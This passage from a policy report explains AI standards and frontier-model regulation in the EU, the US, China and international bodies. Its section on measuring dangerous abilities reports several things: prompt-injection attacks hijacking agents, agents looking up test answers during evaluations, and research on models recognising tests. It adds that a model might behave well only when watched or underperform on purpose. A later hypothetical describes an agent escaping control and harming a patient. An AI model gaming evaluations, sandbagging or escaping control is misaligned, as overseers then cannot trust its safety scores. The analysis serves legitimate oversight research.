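The first AI Act standard to complete this route was EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, through a Commission decision citing it in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the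 Spotlight* (2026) had called it a harmonised standard in July, but companies that followed it that summer did not benefit from the presumption of conformity at that time.

JTC 21 also writes documents that will never have this effect. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one, a technical report that explains how the AI standards fit together. The report contains no requirements, so following it doesn't demonstrate compliance.

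### Who writes and votes on European standards

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, so an American company can take part through its European offices. The national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC give more weight to the votes of larger countries. Commission officials attend meetings as observers but do not draft the standards.

EU law also gives a role in standard-setting to four organisations that represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses, according to the *CEN and CENELEC Work Programme*. They can contribute experts and submit opinions but can't vote.

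Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the committee's members. It had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot force them to change. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

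The complaint matters more because harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice of the EU held in 2016. In 2024 the court also recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards at issue in a dispute over access. Company experts on JTC 21 therefore help write texts with legal effects for their own employers. But if they left, the committee would lose many of the people who know how developers build and test AI systems.

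### Why the AI standards ran late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. That month, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably continue into 2026.

One reason was that the committee started before the law was finished. The Commission sent its request more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, then amended that request in 2025. It was also unusually broad, covering ten areas that included dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Engineers have long specified physical limits, such as how hot a cooker's handle may get, but they have much less experience of defining adequate human oversight of software that screens job applicants.

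JTC 21 couldn't always adopt an existing international standard. CEN has an agreement with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that lets it adopt ISO standards in full. But the Commission found that the goals and definitions in the main ISO standard on AI management did not match those in the AI Act, so it requested a new standard, which became EN 18286.

In September 2025 the standards bodies' technical board postponed some new projects while acknowledging that the market needed them, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In October the bodies' boards told JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that if a draft's public enquiry was positive, the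 bodies would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

According to the law firm CMS, some of the committee's drafters said this would probably do serious harm to standardisation. Critics also thought that a smaller drafting group weakened the principle of consensus. Their concern is reasonable, since a country that finds an error during the enquiry may have to wait until the second edition for a correction, while the first already has legal effect. But the wider committee could still comment on the drafts, and further delay would have left companies to prepare for the law without any standards.

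The delay is one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The EU also gave the standards bodies more work by calling on the Commission, in the preamble to the digital omnibus, to request standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and older product laws, such as those on medical devices.

### Is there a European standard for frontier models?

There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and the European Commission does not appear to have requested one. Its amended request to CEN and CENELEC concerns high-risk systems, as do the ten areas listed in its FAQ. Following EN 18286 could help OpenAI if it sold a recruitment tool, but would not show that the underlying GPT model met the duties for models with systemic risk.

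The AI Act allows for such standards. Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to the duties for general-purpose models, and Article 53 lets developers rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". The Code of Practice is therefore legally a temporary substitute, though it may last a long time. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the first request to appear in the Official Journal. If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would gain legal effect in mid-2030.

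Meanwhile, the Commission is adding detail to the Code through guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an entire report on one of the Code's commitments, which concerns who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes four roles:

- overseeing risk
- owning it
- supporting and monitoring those who own it
- providing assurance that the arrangements work

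The report interprets the Code's wording, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. A company could use it much like a management standard, but would not gain a presumption of conformity.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the international committee

The main international forum is SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run jointly since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size, unlike in CEN. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it, so neither the United States nor China can block a standard alone.

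SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, the set of policies and procedures a company uses to control its work on AI. The company must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier can confirm that it does. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification.

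Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company largely sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and the certifier checks whether it manages risks systematically. The certificate therefore does not mean that Claude, Anthropic's model, has passed a safety test. A company with lenient criteria can still be certified, which is the same weakness as in the Illinois audit.

### What NIST and CAISI contribute

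NIST publishes guidance and has no power to regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Many companies and governments have adopted this structure, but the framework sets no thresholds that models must meet. Private organisations write most American standards. To speed up their work, NIST prepares early texts called "zero drafts" with public comments and gives them to those organisations. One of the first covered the documentation of models and datasets.

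CAISI, part of NIST, works more directly on frontier models. In January 2025, under its old name, it issued a second draft of guidelines on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. In January 2026, it published draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. These cover choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose of the test, running it properly and reporting the results in enough detail for others to interpret them. In February 2026, CAISI also started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

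The draft on benchmarks is among the closest things to a public American standard for measuring models, but it covers only how to test them, not how much ability is too much. For cyberattacks, the June 2026 executive order leaves that decision to the NSA, whose benchmarks and threshold are classified, so developers in other countries can't adopt them.

### How TC260 works with the regulator

China's TC260 is much closer to its regulator than JTC 21 is, because the CAC oversees both the committee and chatbot filings. Companies help draft the standards, and TC260 has admitted some foreign firms, including Microsoft, to its working groups since 2016. But the CAC can use a text as soon as it considers the text useful.

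This makes the Chinese system faster. TC260 published its requirements for chatbot tests as a technical document in February 2024, about seven months after the Interim Measures appeared. Developers could use it to prepare their filings while the committee turned it into the national standard that took effect in November 2025. In Europe, a company gains no presumption of conformity from following a draft standard.

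### Three kinds of standard

The standards described so far do three different jobs.

| Kind | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management process | EN 18286 or ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a procedure and follows it | Whether a model is dangerous |
| Documentation | NIST's zero draft on models and datasets | Companies record the same facts in the same form | Whether the facts are good enough |
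| Measurement | China's standard on chatbot tests | A model reaches a certain score in a defined test | How the model behaves outside the test |

Committees find the first two easier to write because developers can keep their own technical methods. A documentation standard, for example, can require every developer to report its tests of a model's hacking ability without specifying how to run them.

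Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable "AI nutrition label", a data file in a fixed format that would report a model's bias, energy use and sources of training data. Governments could apply their own legal limits to the same file. The label for a distilled model would link to the label of the larger model it was trained to imitate, which would help regulators trace models that stay below compute thresholds. But the three core measures don't cover weapons knowledge, hacking or loss of control. A committee could add fields for these, but the numbers would be comparable only if every developer measured them the same way.

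China's standard, with its fixed samples and pass marks, shows that a government can specify a measurement in detail. If 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen answers pass, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The test works because it estimates how often a chatbot answers ordinary questions badly, whereas frontier evaluations have to find the most a model can do when a skilled person tries to misuse it.

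### Why dangerous abilities are hard to measure

A model's score depends heavily on how testers set it up. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev and colleagues (2024) scored 95% on a set of hacking exercises where the best published result had been 72%. They used ordinary prompting, common tools and several attempts at each task, with no special training. Differences between the models may explain part of the gain. Still, a regulator who had seen only the earlier result would have underestimated what people could do with models already on sale.

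The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Both 5% and 92% would accurately describe the same model. The 92% figure is more relevant if an attacker can easily keep trying without being noticed, and the 5% figure is more relevant if the first failure would alert the target.

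Tests of safeguards have the same problem. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, described tests of whether hidden instructions in emails and files could hijack an AI agent. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. After testers developed new attacks for the model, the best worked 81% of the time against the same agent. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier is similarly limited because it measures protection against one known technique.

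Good tests also become outdated quickly. In August 2024, researchers at Stanford published Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from professional hacking competitions, and the best model solved 17.5% of them without help. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them with 30 attempts at each. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, the test can't show which one is more dangerous. A committee that needs three years to agree on a set of tasks would probably publish it too late to tell leading models apart.

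Published tasks stop being useful even sooner, because the answers can end up in a model's training data. Agents with internet access can also look the answers up, and CAISI reported in late 2025 that some had done so for hacking exercises during its evaluations. Testers can keep the tasks secret, but then outsiders can't check whether they are fair or realistic. For biological weapons there is another reason for secrecy, since a detailed public test might teach people something dangerous.

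Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of both tests and real use. In pairs of one test and one real transcript, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human volunteers and 50% for guessing. The study doesn't show that models behave differently when they recognise a test, and newer models may well be better at spotting tests. But a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would get a misleading safety score, and one that deliberately performed badly could hide a dangerous ability. Testers can make tests more realistic or look for signs of suspicion in a model's reasoning, but they have no agreed way to correct scores for test awareness.

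Wasi and colleagues argue that information security standards such as ISO 27001 govern company processes, which change slowly, while a certified model may respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried during certification. A certificate for a frontier model would therefore have to state the exact version and test conditions, and would need renewing when either changed.

### What a standard for cyberattack tests would have to specify

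The EU and the three US states all want developers to consider whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. To turn that duty into a test that gives the same result in two laboratories, a committee would have to settle at least the following.

| Element | What the standard would have to specify | What is agreed today |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Finding flaws, writing exploits, or running a whole attack alone | Cyberattacks are a severe risk, but the definitions differ |
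| Task set | Which tasks, how realistic they are, who keeps them and when to replace them | No common set |
| Effort | Number of attempts, computing budget and time spent improving prompts | The EU's Code refers to a realistic attacker's resources but gives no figures |
| Tools | Software, internet access and human help | Same as for effort |
| Target | Whether the network has up-to-date software and active defenders | No common rule |
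| Safeguards | Whether to test the model with its refusals and filters switched on | No common rule, though tests of full ability generally need them off |
| Scoring | Average or best result, credit for partial success, and margin of error | No common method |
| Threshold | The result at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model | Each company sets its own, and the NSA's is secret |

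These choices affect one another. A threshold of "solves half the tasks" means little until the standard fixes the tasks and the number of attempts. The standard also needs to include enough tasks. If a model solves 20 out of 40, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, assuming the tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter. Two equally capable models could easily fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

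Setting the threshold is also a political decision. Engineers can estimate how much a model would help a criminal gang, but governments have to decide how much extra risk to accept in return for a tool that also helps defenders repair their networks, because a standards committee has no special authority to make that choice.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading American developers have done some of the early work on standards themselves through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the Forum published technical reports on assessing dangerous capabilities, designing safeguards and using outside assessors. The reports give the companies a shared vocabulary and describe methods that several of them use, but each company chooses its own tests and thresholds.

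The Forum can work faster than a standards committee because it has few members and they have direct access to the models. But the members are the companies that would have to follow the resulting rules. No national bodies vote on its reports, and the leading Chinese developers don't belong to it.

The Forum's reports could still acquire some legal weight in the United States. When California requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", the developer can cite them. The state, and perhaps a court, would then judge the largest companies against practices they helped write. An independent standards body could reduce that influence, but it would need testers who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the same companies.

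## Could common standards keep safety requirements without blocking innovation?

Common standards could reduce the cost of complying with several frontier laws, but for the largest developers that cost appears to be small so far. The standards would be more useful if several governments began testing the same model before release, because each round of tests could add weeks of delay.

The argument for common standards combines three claims:

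1. Different rules make developers pay more than once for the same work.
2. Much of the extra spending does nothing for safety.
3. Common technical standards can remove the duplication while each government keeps its own legal duties.

Wasi and colleagues want laws to define acceptable AI and standards to specify how companies show they comply. Their precedent is the EU's data protection law, which many companies implemented with the help of ISO 27001, an existing information security standard.

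### How much compliance costs

The most useful comparison of compliance costs with spending on models is old and comes from The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding draft of the AI Act then under negotiation. It counted extra internal tests, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system.

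| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €2 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Some of its assumptions were generous, such as five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months. But it left out the costs of protecting model weights and reporting incidents, and it predates the Code of Practice.

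The percentages are also low because the investment includes the full price of chips that a developer can reuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run alone at $41 million, based on Epoch AI's data. The same compliance work would be nearly 3% of that. Training has since become far more expensive, and the paper cites a prediction that a frontier run would cost about $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in the next generation. Even if The Future Society's estimate was ten times too low, compliance would cost only about 1.5% of a billion-dollar run.

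Official estimates of compliance costs mostly cover products such as recruitment software, not frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a quality management system for a high-risk AI system would cost roughly €330,000. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of bringing a high-risk system into compliance at about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year.

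The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed state commission to oversee certain frontier developers. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, funded mostly by fees, assessments and penalties. It was uncertain how companies would respond. If five developers split a cost of $30 million equally, each would pay $6 million, about four times The Future Society's estimate for the largest model.

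*How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that AI laws could cost the US economy billions of dollars but calls such estimates notoriously unreliable. Its author asked three chatbots to estimate costs as if they were compliance officers, and their estimates were much higher than the official ones. But the test used a privacy law and a Commerce Department rule, and chatbot estimates are weak evidence of what companies spend.

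None of these estimates measures duplication. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states. If so, a developer would run its tests once, and each additional jurisdiction would mainly add legal and paperwork costs. The Future Society estimated the cost of documentation and quality management at €360,000, regardless of the model's size. Repeating all of it for five more jurisdictions would cost €1.8 million, less than 0.1% of the investment in a 10^26 FLOP model.

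### Did regulation delay models in Europe?

Companies have held back AI products in Europe, but the best-known cases had little to do with frontier safety. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international launch, because Ireland's data protection regulator had questions about privacy. In June 2024 Apple postponed its AI features in the EU and blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. A month later Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute was over training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

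The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply in any of these cases. Since they took effect, the clearest case of Europeans losing access to a frontier model came in June 2026, when a US export order caused the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies can postpone a European launch without announcing it or explaining why, so the problem may be larger than the public cases suggest.

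Delay could cost a large developer much more than paperwork. Developer A from the earlier example has $10 billion in annual revenue, or about $27 million a day. If holding back a new model for 30 days cost it 5% of its revenue in that period, it would lose $41 million, more than 25 times The Future Society's highest estimate of compliance costs. If three governments each required a 30-day review, one after another, the wait would be 90 days. They could cut it to 30 by sharing one set of tests or by testing at the same time.

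Delays from government testing are mostly a future problem. Neither the EU nor the three US states make developers wait for government tests, and federal testing is officially voluntary. Several plans under discussion in Washington would change that.

### Small firms

Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Developer B has $100 million in revenue and trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. By The Future Society's figures, compliance would cost it a little over 1% of one year's revenue, compared with around 0.02% for developer A. But B has no frontier duties in the three US states, so common EU-US standards would save it almost nothing. Lighter EU duties would save it more.

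Most small firms build products on other companies' models and face different difficulties. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a commissioned interview study, found that the main obstacle for companies was the overlap between the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, rather than the Act itself. A start-up that makes diagnostic software would therefore gain more from consistent EU laws than from an agreement between the EU and California.

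### Does the extra work make models safer?

Copying the same test results into a second form doesn't improve safety, but running a second test might, because evaluators who use different methods find different weaknesses. The US AI Safety Institute's new attacks on an AI agent and Amazon's work on Fable 5 both showed this. If regulators treated every repeated evaluation as waste, they would remove some of the checks most likely to catch a developer's mistakes.

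Some compliance work could be useless even if only one government required it. Harmonising a useless requirement would make it cheaper to meet, but removing it would be better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he feared in 2023 and 2024 that early laws would impose low-value requirements while missing the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first.

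*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that more transparency and documentation could both raise safety and reduce costs. Part of its argument is that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common in an industry, so good records could help a developer defend itself. They should also make it quicker to find out what went wrong after an incident.

The claim that much compliance spending does not improve safety is therefore most convincing for repeated filings, but these are a smaller part of the cost. The Future Society estimates that, for a 10^26 FLOP model, documentation and quality management account for about a quarter of the compliance cost and evaluations for the rest.

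### Ways to share the evidence

Regulators could start by accepting a shared evidence package. The developer would write a common core once and add a short annex for each jurisdiction, much as drug companies do with their shared application format. If the core were written as the machine-readable label that Wasi and colleagues propose, with added fields for dangerous capabilities, software could immediately check it for missing information.

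Mutual recognition of evaluators requires more trust. One government would have to accept that a laboratory approved by another can competently run a hacking test, for example, though it could still decide whether the result was acceptable. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an April policy dialogue said mutual recognition would need common terms, benchmarks and assessment procedures. They also discussed Singapore, which matches companies with outside testers and has added an accreditation programme for those testers. Foreign regulators could use such a programme to decide whose work to trust.

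Recognising audits is harder when only one side requires them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the Great American AI Act draft would require an independent check, while the EU's product rules let a manufacturer declare its own compliance. EU regulators could accept an American audit as extra evidence, but an American regulator could hardly accept a European company's declaration in place of an audit.

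A shared incident format would need agreed definitions as well as a common form. Participants in the dialogue wanted terms that separate near misses from failures. Faveri and colleagues, funded by Google's philanthropic arm, studied earlier efforts in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web, and concluded that shared definitions and measurements should come early. AI incident reporting is new enough that this is still possible.

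### What one developer could share

Suppose developer A releases its 4 × 10^26 FLOP model in early 2027, and an agent running on it later escapes control, disables a hospital's computers and injures a patient. Unlike the escape in the earlier example, this incident is reportable in California, New York and Illinois. It probably also counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code.

| Document | What A could write once | What would stay separate |
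|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Who is responsible, tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and loss of control, risk thresholds, safeguards, protection of weights | Harmful manipulation and wider systemic risks for the EU, unredacted copy for the AI Office, public version for the states |
| Transparency report and EU model report | Description of the model, intended uses, test methods and results | Random samples of answers and the case for accepting the remaining risk for the EU, public summary for the states |
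| Incident notice | Model version, date, what happened, who was harmed, whether A was using the model internally | Legal reasons why the incident qualifies, deadlines, recipients, root cause analysis for the EU |

The incident notice would be the easiest document to share, because a developer could send the same facts to every authority and add the EU's longer analysis later. Each government would still decide which incidents had to be reported.

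A developer could also use the same test results in both reports, but California and the EU ask for different amounts of detail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law dropped an earlier California bill's requirement to disclose testing details. The EU asks for samples of the model's answers. The developer could put everything in one file and publish only part of it, as long as EU officials kept the rest confidential.

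A shared safety framework would also give A's lawyers a good reason to keep the common core vague. California, New York and Illinois make large developers keep the promises in their published frameworks, so each detail that A adds for the EU could become a promise that a state attorney general can enforce. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum level of detail, which the three states have not done.

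For a Chinese filing, A could reuse its description of the model and perhaps its check for hidden backdoors, but little else.

### The plans of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

In June and July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each proposed a system of outside testing. Their companies would have to follow the resulting rules and can afford to do so.

| | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Dario Amodei | Demis Hassabis |
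|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, plus outside assessors it certifies | A government agency or private testers it authorises | A new standards body funded mostly by industry |
| Power to stop a release | None in the US plan | Yes, for four kinds of risk | None at first, but models might later have to pass |
| US state laws | Federal override for frontier safety | Override only by a federal law at least as strong | Not addressed |
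| Other countries | A US-led international forum | Most recommendations also meant for other countries | A US body as the start of shared international standards |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to arguing for common standards. It calls for annual audits under standards that make them "interoperable" across jurisdictions. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline limits delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through untested.

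Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and found that it set out the override of state law more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or who would qualify as an assessor. Congress could therefore remove the state rules before anyone had written the standards meant to replace them.

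At the start of July, Altman added an international plan in which a US-led forum would set standards and give countries and companies that followed them access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) said enforcement would be difficult, since inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant more easily than a training run inside a data centre. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) wanted governments and civil society to help write the standards. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and her co-writers, went further and called for a global agency so that neither a few companies nor a few powerful states would decide the technology's future.

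Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he published his essay on 10 June, two days before the government forced his company's models off the market. He wants compulsory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Anthropic's confidential bill, which Politico published in October 2026, was more cautious and left the decision to block a model to a court.

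David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, dismissed Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation does, but certifying an aircraft takes years and a frontier model may be out of date within months, so the AI industry may not be able to tolerate the same timetable.

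In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for and a federal agency supervises. Developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, and passing could become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, whether open or closed and wherever they came from. All other models would be exempt, which would spare most small firms.

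Altman, Elon Musk and even Sacks praised the plan. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. But FINRA's record is not encouraging. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as restricted, it labelled none, although a consultancy that works with securities litigators found at least 13 that qualified. A former FINRA enforcement chief said some large firms found it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

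Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the fear that all such plans will lead to regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Those companies already have the lawyers and security teams that certification requires. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to companies that run such models, so he has an interest too.

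Foreign companies have less reason to accept an American body. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the US market. China has called for a global organisation open to every country.

### Objections to common standards

Governments that disagree about how strict to be may agree only on the weakest standards. Participants in the dialogue described by Tanner and colleagues raised this risk, and New York's law did become weaker as it moved closer to California's. Supporters can reply that a common format for evidence doesn't limit how strict the law is. The EU could require more safeguards than California based on the same test results. This is a good answer as long as governments standardise only the evidence, not the legal duties.

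Large companies would probably write much of any standard, because they employ many of the people who understand the models. Wasi and colleagues accept that dominant firms can turn standards into trade barriers, for example by tying them to their own software. They recommend open procedures, free reference software and support for smaller participants. These measures would do more to help outsiders use a standard than to help them write one. Public money for independent testers would do more to limit large companies' influence, since FINRA's critics blame part of its leniency on its dependence on the firms it supervises.

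A standard could also lock in today's unreliable tests. Hassabis suggests updating the evaluations perhaps every quarter and retiring those that have become too easy. Wasi and colleagues want modular standards so that a committee can replace one part without reopening the rest. Frequent changes would keep the tests useful but make mutual recognition harder. A regulator in Seoul might not be able to compare results from the spring version with results from the autumn one. Governments would need to adopt new versions on the same date, or accept old results for a fixed period.

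Standards can also make political choices look technical. One participant in the dialogue wanted to use "interoperability" only for systems that exchange information, and "compatibility" where laws differ, so that nobody mistakes a contested policy for a technical necessity. Publishing raw results and leaving the pass mark to legislators avoids only part of the problem, because someone must still choose what to measure. Leaving harmful manipulation out of a common test would make little difference to American developers, but the EU would lose evidence on one of the four risks its Code always covers.

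The last objection to common standards is that different rules let governments learn which ones work. CSIS sees the US states as laboratories for federal law, and OpenAI wants Congress to build on what the states have tried. An essay published by Lawfare argues, however, that legislators rarely treat laws as experiments by stating a testable hypothesis and analysing the results, and that laws without an expiry date tend to stay in force. California and Illinois could still provide a useful comparison, since only Illinois requires audits. But most leading developers will have to follow both laws, and the states keep incident reports largely confidential, so it may be impossible to tell whether the audits helped. Common incident definitions and published totals would make it easier to learn from different rules.

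## What have governments already agreed across borders?

Governments have agreed on one binding AI treaty, which is not yet in force. The rest is voluntary codes, joint research and political declarations, and none of it places a legal duty directly on frontier developers.

| Agreement | What participants commit to | Effect on domestic frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Once it is in force, governments must take measures against AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None in the EU, which relies on the AI Act |
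| Hiroshima code and OECD reports | Companies that volunteer answer a questionnaire about their practices | Indirect at most, mainly in Japan |
| Network of AI institutes | Members compare methods and run joint tests | None, but the EU's regulator takes part |
| AI summits | Governments endorse shared principles | Indirect, through the company commitments made in Seoul |
| UN and G20 work | Experts report and governments discuss | None visible so far |

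### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. China, South Korea and Singapore had not signed. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

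The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three from members. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. After that, a country that did not help draft it, such as China, could join only by invitation and with the consent of every party.

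The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) imposes duties on states. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including testing systems before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether to ban some uses of AI, and must report on its progress within two years of joining. The convention sets no compute threshold, deadline for reporting incidents or fines, and parties settle disputes by negotiation.

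Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, they can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and they must declare which. The EU and Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their choice.

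Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the treaty's published drafts with an earlier feasibility study and found that the negotiators had lowered protection, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. It is hard to establish which governments wanted this because the drafting group met in private and the public records of the main sessions omit national positions. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Stoyanova argues, however, that the treaty's abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, because governments must interpret them in line with human rights law.

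The EU is implementing the convention through the AI Act and other existing EU law, so ratification gave developers no new duties. The convention could still affect the dispute over agents that escape during tests. Like the AI Act, it exempts research before release, but not testing with the "potential to interfere with human rights". That exception is broader than the Act's exception for real-world tests. An agent that breaks into a company and copies its customers' records arguably interferes with the customers' privacy. Once the convention is in force, the Commission could cite it in favour of a narrow research exemption. The companies could reply that the EU's declaration applies the convention only to businesses that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

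Ratification might change even less in the United States. The convention lets a federal country make a reservation for matters that fall to its states. The federal government then only has to tell the states about the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. Ratification could matter more in Britain, which has no frontier AI law, but Britain too could choose "other appropriate measures".

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's reports

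In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan, which held the G7 presidency, named the project the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 later asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

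The OECD's public register contains 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. Many companies reported in both years. The 2026 reports include ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, as well as from the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. Ten of the 2026 reports are from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had no reports in the register for 2025. No Chinese organisation has reported.

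In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). Mistral was among them but had not appeared in the register by 19 November.

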